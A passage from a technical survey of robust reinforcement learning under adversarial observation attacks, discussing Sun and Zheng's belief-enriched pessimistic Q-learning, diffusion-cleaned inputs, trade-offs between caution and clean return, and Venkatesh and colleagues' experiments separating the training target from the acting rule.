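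These guarantees are about the network's Q-values, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct for an agent with accurate observations. The rule allows for an error in the current observation but not for errors in later ones. Liang and colleagues criticise such methods because an action that looks safe at one step can lead to a state in which the next attack does great harm.

### Using the rule in training as well

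*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) uses the maximin rule both to choose actions and to train the Q-function. In the basic version, the Q-function is a table, and the agent sees the true states during training. Each step runs as follows:

1. The algorithm applies the maximin rule to the current Q-values to get an action π(ŝ) for every possible observation.
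2. For every true state s, it finds the observation ω(s) in B(s) that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value in s.
3. The simulated attacker shows the agent ω(s), and the agent takes the maximin action for it, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
4. The environment pays the reward r and moves on to s'.
5. The algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ Q(s', π(ω(s'))).

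The agent therefore trains on altered observations like those it would face under attack. WocaR-DQN and SA-DQN instead choose their training actions from true states, which Sun and Zheng consider a weakness.

Since ω(s') triggers the worst action that the attacker can bring about in s', the target in step 5 is the worst-attack target from the previous section, applied to the maximin policy. The algorithm therefore contains two different minima:

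- To evaluate a policy, the worst-attack critic keeps the true state fixed and varies the observation. It calculates min Q(s, π(ŝ)) over the observations ŝ in B(s), which shows how much a policy that can be fooled would still earn.
- To choose an action, the maximin rule keeps the observation fixed and varies the true state. It suits an agent that knows it may be fooled.

The difference shows up in the earlier example if the attacker can report any of the three states as any other. An ordinary agent goes left when it observes state 1 or 2, and right when it observes state 3. When the true state is 3, the attacker can make it go left by reporting state 1 or 2, so its worst-attack value there is −50. This number measures the weakness of the policy but does not by itself give the agent a better action. The maximin agent goes right whatever it observes, which is worth 2, 3 and 2 in states 1,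 2 and 3.

The maximin rule can also guard against states that are further from the true state than the attacker's budget ε. If the true state lies ε to one side of the observation and the worst candidate lies ε to the other, the agent prepares for a state 2ε from the one it is in.

For larger problems, Sun and Zheng replace the table with a network. They start from a trained DQN and use PGD to approximate the attacker. The training target also changes:

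r + γ max min Q(m, a')

The minimum now runs over the set M of candidates for the next state, and the maximum over the actions a'. The table version picks an action by the maximin rule but uses its value at the true next state. The network version uses the chosen action's lowest value over all the candidates. If the true next state in the example is state 2, the ordinary target uses a value of 9, the table version 3 and the network version 2. The printed pseudocode pairs each transition with the candidates for the current state instead of the next one, which is probably an indexing error.

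### Why the values may never settle

Like the worst-attack critic, the table version is guaranteed to converge only if the policy stays fixed, but the maximin policy can change after every update. Sun and Zheng give an example with two sets of Q-values that differ by at most 10. The maximin rule picks an action worth 11 under the first set and a different action worth 0 under the second. After one update the difference is 11γ, which exceeds 10 if γ is above 10/11. The update can therefore move two estimates further apart, so the usual proof of convergence fails.

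A simpler case shows that there may be no stable answer. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and an attacker can always report one as the other. The agent can go to A or go to B, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it changes rooms. Every observation is compatible with both rooms, so the maximin rule picks the same action each time.

If that action is "go to A", the agent ends up staying in A and earning nothing, so the action's lowest value is 0. Going to B once and always choosing "go to A" after that is worth at least γ from either room, because the agent earns 1 on the way back. The maximin rule therefore switches to "go to B", and then, by the same reasoning, back to "go to A". Under the Q-values for either policy, the rule chooses the other one, so the updates can't settle.

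The network version's target avoids this problem if the candidates for each next state are fixed. Taking a minimum over the candidates and then a maximum over actions cannot increase the difference between two estimates, so the update is a contraction for γ below 1. Venkatesh and colleagues use this target in a table version and treat Sun and Zheng's counterexample as applying to it, but the counterexample applies only to the target that uses Q at the true state. The full training loop still has no convergence guarantee, because the candidates can depend on what the attacker has shown, and the attacker adapts to the Q-values.

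A stable answer can also be far too low. In the two-room example, the network version's target gives both rooms a value of 0, because each action earns nothing in one of the rooms. Yet an agent that alternates between the two actions earns 1 at every step after the first. It doesn't need to trust its observations, because after "go to A" it must be in A. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues suggested history-dependent policies as a topic for further work.

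### Keeping track of the possible states

Sun and Zheng's agent uses its history to maintain a belief set M of all the true states it could be in. At the start, M contains every state within ε of the first observation. After that, the agent updates it in two steps:

- Propagate: after taking action a, replace M with every state s' for which P(s' | m, a) > 0 for some m in M.
- Filter: when the next observation ŝ arrives, keep only the states that also lie in B(ŝ).

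The update never discards the true state. If the true state is in M, propagation includes the true next state, and filtering keeps it because the observation is within ε of it. This guarantee requires the agent to know the budget, or an upper limit on it, and which transitions are possible.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor with numbered cells, where the reported position can be off by one. The agent is in cell 5 and observes 5, so M is {4, 5, 6}. It moves one cell to the right, which changes M to {5, 6, 7}. If it then observes 7, which is consistent with cells 6, 7 and 8, M shrinks to {6, 7}. Another move to the right changes M to {7, 8}. If the agent then observes 6, which is consistent with cells 5, 6 and 7, M contains only its true cell, 7.

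The agent found its position here because the errors varied. If every observation were correct, or if an attacker always added the same error, M would still contain three cells after each move, because the agent couldn't tell whether the observations were correct or always off by one cell in the same direction. Only a wall or some other landmark would narrow M further.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured the size of belief sets on a five-by-five grid, where an observation leaves at most five possible cells. After filtering, an average of 3.64 cells remained without an attack and 2.53 under attack, and the true cell was always among them. An agent with a belief set can therefore be less certain of its position, and so more cautious, when nobody is attacking it.

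### Approximate beliefs and cleaned images

Exact belief sets are impractical when the state has many continuous dimensions, because the overlaps become too hard to compute. Sun and Zheng's first method for such problems, BP-DQN, uses a particle filter, a neural network that keeps 30 guesses about the situation, called particles, and updates them with each new action and observation. A second network turns each particle into a predicted state, and the agent applies the maximin rule to the 30 predictions.

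Sun and Zheng trained the particle filter on only 30 episodes, in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. The filter no longer guarantees that the true state is among the candidates. The maximin rule doesn't protect against a state that the particles miss, and an attacker might deliberately mislead the filter. Sun and Zheng leave the design of such an attacker as an open problem.

Their second method, DP-DQN, is for images and does not use history. It relies on the fact that attacks on individual pixels usually produce pictures the game could never display. In Pong, for example, a white bar always has a brightness of 236 out of 255, but an attack with a budget of 15/255 spreads its pixels over values from 221 to 251. DP-DQN cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into realistic ones by removing the noise in small steps. It produces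 four cleaned images from each observation, and the agent applies the maximin rule to them.

One version, DP-DQN-O, uses a standard diffusion model, and the other, DP-DQN-F, uses a faster one that needs fewer steps. Sun and Zheng describe the approach as independent of the attack budget. They used one trained policy for all budgets but adjusted the cleaning at test time. DP-DQN-O used 10 steps for the two smaller budgets and 30 for the largest, and the settings for DP-DQN-F in Pong also varied with the type of attack. They report that extra steps do not reduce DP-DQN-O's reward, so a designer who doesn't know the budget could use many steps and accept the slower speed.

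### Results on the continuous grid

Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN on a 10-by-10-unit map with walls, a pot of gold worth 200 and a bomb worth −50. The agent moves half a unit and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. The table shows the average rewards over 10 episodes.

| Method | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.5 | PA-AD, ε = 0.1 | PA-AD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | 128 | −53 | −10.7 | −35.9 |
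| SA-DQN | 20.8 | 46 | −100 | −97.5 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 | −100 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 165 | 176 | 171.9 | 177.2 |

BP-DQN loses no clean return here and keeps nearly all of its reward under these attacks. Its weakest result is 114, against MinBest with a budget of 0.5. Plain DQN scored 98.2 in that test, but both results varied so much between episodes that the difference means little.

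WocaR-DQN agents failed even without an attack, either wandering around or running into the bomb. Sun and Zheng conjecture that the method does poorly partly because it trains on true states but is tested on altered ones, and partly because its interval bounds are approximate. They also suspect that the task is hard for such methods. An altered position on a map is usually another valid position, whereas an altered image in Pong still shows the same scene. Without an attack the observations are correct, so loose bounds are a more plausible reason for that failure than the mismatch between training and testing.

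BP-DQN also had a training advantage in this comparison, because it started from a DQN that could already do the task and then trained for another 1 million frames. Sun and Zheng trained WocaR-DQN and SA-DQN for 1 million frames with the default settings from the original papers. The score of −63 shows that WocaR-DQN can fail badly on a new task, but not how well it would do after careful tuning.

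One experiment tested the parts of BP-DQN separately under PGD with a budget of 0.5. The maximin rule alone, applied to random states from the whole ball, scored −71, no better than plain DQN's −53. A plain DQN that acted on a single prediction from the particle filter scored 45.7, and the full method scored 176. The rule appears to need a narrow set of candidate states to be useful. However, the version with the maximin rule alone used a Q-network trained with the narrower sets, so the test does not fully isolate the rule's effect.

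### Results on Pong and Freeway

The table gives the Atari scores without an attack and under PA-AD with budgets of 3/255 and 15/255. Freeway is a game about crossing a busy road.

| Method | Pong: no attack | Pong: 3/255 | Pong: 15/255 | Freeway: no attack | Freeway: 3/255 | Freeway: 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −19 | −21 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 18.7 | −20 | 30 | 9.5 | 0 |
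| RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 | 19.7 | −21 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 28.9 |

The advantage of DP-DQN is clearest at the largest budget, where the other methods lose almost every point in Pong. In Freeway, WocaR-DQN scores more at 15/255 than at 3/255. Sun and Zheng explain that it learned to always move forward, whatever it observed, so attacks on its observations cannot stop it from earning about 21 points. At 3/255, RADIAL-DQN does better than either version of DP-DQN in both games. RADIAL-DQN's results here come from models its developers had already trained, and they are much better than those Liang and colleagues reported for the same method.

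Without an attack, DP-DQN-O scores 1.1 points less than plain DQN in Pong and about 15% less in Freeway. The faster version loses 0.2 points in Pong and about 8% in Freeway. Sun and Zheng conjecture that no fixed policy can be the best against every type of attack, and suggest adapting the policy to the attack the agent actually faces. Cleaning the images may also lower the scores, since it alters images that were already correct, but they did not test this separately.

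Most of the protection in Pong seems to come from the cleaning. Under PA-AD at 15/255, the maximin rule alone scored −21, a plain DQN with one cleaned image scored 18.8, and the full method scored 19.3. The last two scores are too close to show that the maximin rule adds anything. The cleaning relies on the attacker leaving the content of the image intact. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that DP-DQN's scores in both games fall sharply when the attacker shows realistic images of a different situation.

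### Speed and the need for true states

Both methods make the agent slower than WocaR-DQN does. On the grid, BP-DQN processed 192 frames per second, compared with 721 for WocaR-DQN. In Pong, DP-DQN-O processed 6.6 frames per second, DP-DQN-F 93, and WocaR-DQN 635. Training in Pong took roughly 50 hours for DP-DQN-O and 43 for DP-DQN-F, about as long as for WocaR-DQN.

All of these results depend on a training environment that reveals the true states. Sun and Zheng also trained both methods with an attacker altering every observation, except in 30 clean episodes used for the particle filter or the diffusion model. In Freeway, DP-DQN-F's score without an attack fell only from 31.2 to 29.4. On the grid, where the attacker had a budget of 0.1 during training, BP-DQN's return fell from 163 to 102 without an attack and from 177.2 to 13.1 under PA-AD with a budget of 0.5.

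## What overly conservative means and where it comes from

Researchers often describe worst-case methods as overly conservative. They may mean that the critic's value estimates are low, that the agent behaves cautiously, or that the agent receives less reward when its observations are correct. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

In the example with left, right and wait, suppose a critic's estimates are all 100 too low. The maximin agent still goes right, because the order of the actions is the same. Underestimates affect behaviour only if they are larger for some actions or states than for others. Cautious behaviour also doesn't always reduce clean return. If two routes home are equally long and only one passes a bomb, an agent that takes the other route loses no clean return. A low clean return can also have causes other than caution, as with the WocaR-DQN agents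 that ran into the bomb on Sun and Zheng's grid when there was no attack.

An agent is overly conservative if a less cautious policy would earn more reward on average under the observation errors the agent actually meets. This depends on how often its observations are wrong, and by how much. Even if caution lowers the agent's reward when observations are accurate, the protection it gives may justify that loss.

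### When caution pays

Suppose the agent observes state 1, but the true state is 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Going left is then worth

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

on average, while going right is worth 2 in both states. The two are equal when p is 8/60, or about 13%. If p is 1%, left is worth 9.4, and the maximin agent gives up 7.4 by going right. If p is 30%, left is worth −8, and going right gains 10. The maximin agent goes right in both cases.

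An attacker can raise p only to a limited extent. If the agent is in state 3 in 5% of cases and in state 1 otherwise, an attacker that always reports state 1 raises p to 5%. Left is still worth 7, so the maximin rule is too cautious even under constant attack, unless the attacker can also lead the agent into state 3 more often.

The same calculation works for whole episodes. Compared with an ordinary policy, a cautious one loses some clean return and gains some return under attack. It earns more on average if the share of episodes with an attack exceeds

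clean loss / (clean loss + gain under attack).

In the example, this is 8/(8 + 52), or 13% again. For the WocaR agents that Liang and colleagues tested against PA-AD, the break-even share is 19% on HalfCheetah and less than 2% on Ant. The same method may therefore be too cautious for one robot and worth using on another, even if both are attacked equally often.

The strength of the errors also matters. If the HalfCheetah agent faces random noise of the same maximum size instead of PA-AD, WocaR gains much less, and the break-even share rises from 19% to 69%. With no errors, any loss in clean performance is excessive, and Venkatesh and colleagues found that the maximin rule can be too cautious in this case.

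### How the excess arises

One cause is a budget that is too large for the task. For example, a small robot might be in a corridor two metres wide. If the error in its reported position is at most 0.2 metres, any reported position in the middle 1.6 metres guarantees that it isn't touching a wall. If the error can reach 1 metre, no reported position can guarantee that.

A budget that looks large in pixels can be small for the task, because its size matters relative to the distance between situations that call for different actions. Sun and colleagues showed in 2025 that changing the pixels of driving-simulator images by up to 15/255 adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were.

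Loose bounds have a similar effect if they are looser for some actions than for others. Suppose the agent has ruled out state 3, so left is worth at least 9 and right at least 2. If the computed lower bounds are 1 for left and 1.5 for right, the agent goes right and gives up 8 in state 1 or 6 in state 2. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues avoided plain interval bounds because other researchers had reported that training with bounds that loose was unstable. They used a tighter method that takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

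An attacker can also exploit the maximin rule to make the agent prepare for a state up to 2ε from the true one. Suppose there is a wall at position 10, and ε is 1. With a correct observation, an agent at 8.2 considers positions up to 9.2 and keeps going. If an attacker reports 9.2, the agent considers positions up to 10.2 and its own caution makes it stop, although the wall is still 1.8 away. With correct observations, the worst candidate is at most ε from the true state, so the extra distance increases the loss under attack but not the clean loss. Sun and Zheng call it overly conservative to consider the whole ball and ignore the agent's history, which is why they added belief sets.

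Most methods also assume that the attacker can strike at every step. Suppose a short path runs along a cliff for five steps, and an attack on any of them makes the agent fall. The path is worth 10 if the agent gets through and −50 if it falls, while a detour is worth 2. If the attacker strikes each step with probability 1%, the agent falls about 4.9% of the time, and the short path is worth about 7 on average. The detour is better only if the probability is above about 2.8%, but an agent trained for constant attacks takes it even when attacks are rarer.

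Experiments with rarer attacks show how much this assumption can matter. In 2025, Sun and colleagues used false but realistic images to attack a plain DQN agent playing Freeway. Its score fell from 34.1 to 1.2 when they attacked every step, but only to 19.6 when they attacked at most a quarter of the steps, even though they chose steps where a wrong action would do the most harm. But another version of their attack, which keeps up a consistent false story between strikes, lowered the score to 6.2 with the same limit.

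Small underestimates also accumulate, because each training target uses values learned from earlier targets. If every minimum adds an underestimate of b, the critic's values end up too low by γb/(1 − γ), which is 9b for γ = 0.9 and 99b for γ = 0.99. Lowering all values equally wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, but the underestimate is probably larger near hazards, so the agent may learn to avoid whole areas.

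The minima can even combine into a sequence of events that could never happen. The values of 0 in the two-room example require the agent to always be in the room it is heading for already, even if it has just gone to the other one. A worst-attack critic with exact sets of reachable actions doesn't have this problem, because its values are based on sequences that an attacker could carry out in full. It is too pessimistic only if real attacks are rarer or weaker than it assumes.

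### Guarding against the wrong errors

An agent can be too cautious about one kind of error and have no protection against another. SHIFT, a 2025 attack by Sun and colleagues, uses a diffusion model that has learned which images tend to follow a given history. It steers this model towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. In the driving simulator, the attack can remove a pedestrian from a crossing or make the car appear to have already passed the crossing.

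A pixel budget of the usual size doesn't cover such images. When the researchers attacked every step with the version that alters objects in the scene, WocaR-DQN got the lowest possible score in Pong, −21. In the driving simulator, it scored 5.2, while a plain DQN scored 9.8 under the same attack and 40.3 without one, so the worst-case training gave no visible protection.

A larger budget would not solve this. Removing a dark figure from a light road changes some pixels by a large part of their range. A ball wide enough to contain that image would also contain a vast number of unrelated images, and an agent that guarded against all of them could learn very little from its camera. A useful perturbation set would have to contain plausible false scenes without all the meaningless images within the same distance.

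### A limit on the loss from pessimism

Sun and Zheng prove an upper limit on how much an agent can lose with the maximin rule. They compare the best possible values with correct observations, Q*, with the values of the maximin policy under attack. They analyse a table version that updates all values in each round. After enough rounds, the largest difference is at most

(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)² × Δ, where Δ = 2εγ (l_r + l_p |S| R_max / (1 − γ)).

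Here l_r is the reward slope, the most the reward can change per unit of distance between two states. l_p is the transition slope, the corresponding limit for the probability of reaching any given next state. |S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest reward.

The proof starts from the fact that the true state and the worst candidate can be 2ε apart. The expression in brackets limits how steeply the values can change with the state, so the result of one pessimistic update is lower than that of an ordinary one by at most Δ. Over many updates, the error in the values can grow to Δ/(1 − γ). The agent chooses its actions using these inaccurate values, which multiplies the possible loss by a further factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

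At ordinary settings, the limit is too high to be useful. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1, a reward slope of 1 and a transition slope of 0, Δ is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18, and the limit is 190 × 0.18 = 34.2. But the agent can't earn more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so it can't lose more than 10 either. The limit falls below 10 only if ε is less than about 0.029. For γ = 0.99, where the largest possible return is 100, ε would have to be less than about 0.0025.

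A transition slope of 0 is also the most favourable case, because the next state then depends only on the action. On a grid with 25 states, a slope of 0.01 would raise the limit from 34.2 to about 120. With infinitely many states and any positive slope, the formula gives no finite limit.

The result shows that the possible loss shrinks in proportion to ε. But it doesn't show how much of that loss comes from caution, because the difference between the two values also includes the damage done by the attacker.

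### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there may be no single policy that is best under attack from every starting state. Their proof uses the earlier circle of three states, where the agent should move on from state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99, three simple policies have these worst-attack values:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
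|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A policy that is best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would always have to stay there. If it ever moved when it observed state 1, the attacker could report states 2 and 3 as state 1 and reduce its reward. The policy must therefore stay whatever it observes, but then it earns nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin earns 50.

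This argument assumes, among other things, that the policy must be best from every starting state at once. Sun and Zheng point out that if the designer knows how likely each starting state is, some policy has the highest average worst-attack value. Using this average determines which policy to choose but doesn't remove the loss in reward. If all three states are equally likely at the start, always staying earns 67 on average, while the best policy with correct observations earns 100.

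The argument also assumes that the agent has no memory. An agent that remembers what it has done and knows that it starts in state 1 can move on once and then stay forever. It then earns a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the attacker shows it, so it has no trade-off to make.

The attacker must also be able to confuse states that call for different actions. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rule this out by assuming that the best action for each state is the same throughout the ball around it. The ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action whatever the attacker shows. Its value under the worst attack equals its value without an attacker, and no policy can do better than that under attack, so the same policy is best in both cases.

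Li and colleagues prove that the assumption fails only within ε of a state where two actions are equally good or where the optimal values jump. They estimate that the share of such states is around ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. This share would be negligible for images.

This estimate looks too low. If the best action differs between two neighboring regions, the states where the two actions tie normally form a boundary between the regions, not a few isolated points. Suppose a flat boundary parallel to one face cuts a unit cube in half. The states within ε of the boundary make up a fraction 2ε of the cube in any number of dimensions, which is 20% for ε = 0.1. An agent may also spend much of its time near such a boundary, for example when it walks past a hazard.

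The assumption is more plausible for slight pixel noise, which leaves the scene recognisable, than for errors in a reported position. The assumption fails in the left, right and wait example, where left is best in state 1 and right is best in state 3. An agent that can't tell these states apart has to accept a loss in one of them.

### Robustness without a pessimistic target

If the ordinary optimal policy is already robust, we still have to explain why ordinary training produces such fragile agents. Li and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that training keeps the Q-function's average error small, while robustness requires its largest error to be small. Imagine states on a line of length 1, and an attacker who can shift each observation by up to ε = 0.01. A Q-function could be badly wrong in 50 tiny intervals, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.02 apart. Together they cover only 0.05% of the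 states, so the agent almost never encounters them in training. Yet the attacker can shift the observation into one of them from practically any state.

Their method, CAR-DQN, keeps the ordinary Q-learning target but requires the network to match it at every observation in the ball. For each stored transition, it minimises

max | r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(ŝ, a) |,

where the outer maximum is over the observations ŝ in B(s) and the inner one over the next actions a'. Transitions with larger errors get more weight. There is no minimum over errors in the target, so the critic isn't pessimistic.

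With a pixel budget of 1/255, CAR-DQN lost little of its score under attack. In BankHeist, it scored 1350 without an attack and 1348 under a PGD attack, while plain DQN scored 1317 and 22. In a separate test on RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 under attack. Giving all transitions the same weight lowered the RoadRunner scores to 40,890 and 36,760, but the agent still scored 1316 under attack in BankHeist. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the search within the ball.

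These results fit the theory but are a weak test of whether the trade-off is inherent. WocaR-DQN scored 1315 and 1312 in the same BankHeist comparison, so even a method with a pessimistic critic gave up almost no clean return at this small budget. When the attacker can change the content of the image, the assumption and the protection both fail. CAR-DQN scored 0.9 under the SHIFT attack in the driving simulator.

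### Why the conflict remains in practice

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends this approach to PPO. But even if one policy is best both with and without an attacker, training may not find it. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. In its theoretical model, the attacker can only show observations that leave the best action unchanged, so the same policy is best in both cases by definition.

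Training usually improves a policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small change improves. The strongest attacker makes this more likely because it sharply lowers the return of fragile policies and hardly affects robust ones. If every gradual path from a poor robust policy to a good robust one passes through fragile policies, the agent gets stuck at the poor one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at such a poor policy.

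To test this on simulated robots, the researchers compared plain PPO with ARPO, a version trained directly against the strongest attacker they could find. They also tested a remedy, BAR-PPO, whose simulated attacker tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible rather than do the most harm. Its training objective also includes the ordinary return. The table shows each method's return without attacks, then its lowest return across six attacks. The last two columns use the formula above to show what share of episodes must be attacked before each method earns more than plain PPO.

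| Robot | Plain PPO | ARPO | BAR-PPO | Break-even, ARPO | Break-even, BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 | 52% | 0% |
| Walker | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 | 73% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 | 74% | 6% |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 | 44% | 6% |

ARPO loses between 32% and 72% of the clean return. On Walker and HalfCheetah, it would be worth using only if nearly three quarters of episodes involved a severe attack. BAR-PPO has a higher return than ARPO on every robot, with and without an attack, so ARPO's extra caution doesn't give it better protection.

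Both parts of the remedy seem to matter. When Li and colleagues added the ordinary return to ARPO's objective, its clean return on HalfCheetah rose from 1412 to 4997, slightly above BAR-PPO's. But BAR-PPO's lowest return under attack was almost three times that of the modified ARPO. Measured clean losses also depend on the implementation. In this comparison, WocaR's clean return on Ant was 24% below plain PPO's, while Liang and colleagues had found a gap of less than 2%.

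The experiments are good evidence that much of the clean loss comes from the training process, since a different simulated attacker and objective recovered nearly all of it. They don't show that perfect training would make a policy robust without reducing its return. BAR-PPO still loses between 34% and 64% of its clean return under the most damaging attack, while a policy that was optimal both with and without attacks would lose nothing. Such a policy probably doesn't exist for these robots, because the best motor torques normally change gradually with the robot's position and speed, so two nearby states rarely have exactly the same best action.

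## Whether the protection comes from training or from the rule used when acting

The pessimistic agent of Sun and Zheng uses the maximin rule both to compute the learning target for its Q-function and to choose each action. The pessimistic target adds computation only during training, but the acting rule requires the agent to update and search its belief set before every decision, for as long as it is in use. If pessimistic training made the Q-function robust by itself, a designer could train that way and then switch to the greedy rule, which requires less computation because it takes the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this by changing the target and the acting rule separately.

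### Two Q-functions, each with two rules

The experiment compares two training methods. Both start from the same ordinary Q-function and continue training under attack, and in both the agent picks its training actions by the maximin rule over its belief set. Only the targets differ:

- Pessimistic Q-learning uses the target from the network version of Sun and Zheng, r + γ max min Q(m, a').
- PB-GT, short for "pessimistic behavior, greedy target", uses the ordinary target r + γ max Q(s', a') at the true next state s'.

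Testing each of the two Q-functions with both the greedy rule and the maximin rule gives four variants. Ordinary Q-learning with the greedy rule is a baseline.

Comparing the two rules on one Q-function isolates the effect of the rule, because nothing else changes. Comparing the two Q-functions under one rule isolates the effect of the training target less well, because the maximin action depends on the Q-values. Once the two targets produce different Q-values, the agents take different actions in training and visit different states. A difference between the agents can then come from the target or from the states they learned about.

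In theory, PB-GT should give little protection on its own. With γ below 1, the ordinary target leads to the same Q-values whichever rule picks the training actions, as long as the agent tries every action in every state often enough. These Q-values are for an agent with correct observations, and an attacker can exploit them even if they are accurate.

### Results on a small grid

The main test uses a five-by-five grid. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching a cell with gold and loses 10 for reaching a cell with a bomb. The episode ends when the agent reaches gold or a bomb, or after 1000 steps. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or any cell next to it. Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the whole procedure in 500 independent training runs, each with a different seed, and tested each agent for 100 episodes per condition.

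They trained 21 attackers by reinforcement learning. Fifteen observe only the true cell, with three trained against each of the four variants and three against ordinary Q-learning. The other six also observe the agent's belief set, with three trained against each of the two variants that use the maximin rule. The "worst of 22" is an agent's lowest return across the 21 attackers and the condition without an attack, which is included because an attacker can report the true cell. The "own attackers" column averages a variant's returns against the three attackers trained against it. For the maximin variants, these are the attackers that observe the belief set.

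| Q-function | Acting rule | Clean mean | Clean median | Own attackers | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.35 | 7.38 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −788 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | 7.09 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.45 | 7.44 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −732 | −828 | −611 | −848 |

In the worst of the 22 conditions, maximin beats greedy on 89.6% of seeds for the pessimistic Q-function and on 76.4% for the PB-GT Q-function. When both use maximin, the pessimistic Q-function does better on 65.4% of seeds. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the rule used when acting and that the pessimistic target adds a smaller gain.

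The average returns make it less clear how much protection comes from training and how much from the rule. Starting from PB-GT with the greedy rule, switching to maximin gains 102 points in the worst condition, and adding the pessimistic target gains another 104. In the reverse order, the pessimistic target loses 25 points and the switch to maximin then gains 231. On this grid the target therefore doesn't help a greedy agent, but it adds about as much to a maximin agent as the maximin rule adds to PB-GT. A designer can't train pessimistically and then skip the search when acting, because the pessimistic Q-function with the greedy rule does slightly worse under attack than ordinary Q-learning.

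Training on attacked observations also helps little by itself. PB-GT with the greedy rule beats ordinary Q-learning on 59% of seeds when each faces its own attackers, and their average returns are close. In the worst condition the two tie on three quarters of seeds, probably because both are near the lowest possible return of about −1000.

None of these agents is safe in absolute terms. The average of −744 in the worst condition means roughly three quarters of episodes ran to the step limit, whereas walking straight into the bomb would lose at most 17 points from anywhere on the grid.

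### Attackers that see the belief set

How much a false report harms a maximin agent depends on the agent's belief set, because the agent looks for the worst case only among the cells it has not ruled out. The agent can pass through the same cell twice with different belief sets, and the most damaging report may differ between the two visits, but an attacker that observes only the true cell has to give the same report both times.

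When Venkatesh and colleagues let the attackers see the belief set, the maximin agents' average return against their own attackers fell from −159 to −435 with the pessimistic Q-function and from −352 to −611 with the PB-GT Q-function. Switching PB-GT from greedy to maximin had seemed to gain 212 points against the weaker attackers, but it lost 47 against these stronger ones. The pessimistic target looks more valuable in this test, since it beats PB-GT on 79% of seeds when both agents use maximin.

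Even the stronger attackers are far from the best possible. The pessimistic maximin agent averages −435 against them and −687 when nobody attacks, so they did less harm than always reporting the truth would have. This agent got its worst return with correct observations alone on 268 of the 500 seeds, and against attackers that see the belief set on 148. The attackers may be weak partly because they trained against agents from only three seeds and were then used against all 500. The true worst-attack values may be much lower than the measured ones, especially for the maximin variants.

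### Why the agent fails when nobody attacks

The pessimistic Q-function can still lead an agent to the gold. With the greedy rule and correct observations, its median return is 7.09, close to the 7.38 of ordinary Q-learning, though a minority of seeds do badly and pull the mean down to −15. With the maximin rule, the same Q-function has a mean return of −687.

The agent doesn't know that its observations are correct, and it still considers between three and four cells possible at a typical step. If one of those cells is next to the bomb, the move that leads to the gold from the true cell may lead into the bomb from that cell, so the agent moves elsewhere. Because the grid and the rule are deterministic, an agent that returns to the same cell with the same belief set makes the same move again, and it can loop until the episode ends. In a log of 50 seeds, 69.7% of the pessimistic agent's clean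 episodes reached the 1000-step limit, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. For PB-GT with maximin, the share was 73.5%.

The Q-values don't show how much reward the agent can lose this way, for the same reason as in the example with three states. One wasted move appears to lose only a point or two, so wasting a move to avoid a possible loss of 10 looks worthwhile every time, and the agent can do it a thousand times.

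Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the loss is so large because a one-cell error is big on such a small map. They have not tested this on a larger grid, although the results from their other two environments fit the explanation.

### A continuous grid

The second environment is a continuous version of the same map, five units wide, with a second bomb beside the gold and a barrier that leaves a narrow gap. The agent moves half a unit per step for at most 100 steps, and the attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.25. The perturbation set covers about 1% of the map, compared with up to 20% on the small grid. The agent replaces the belief set with a box computed from the exact rules of movement and checks a lattice of nine points in it.

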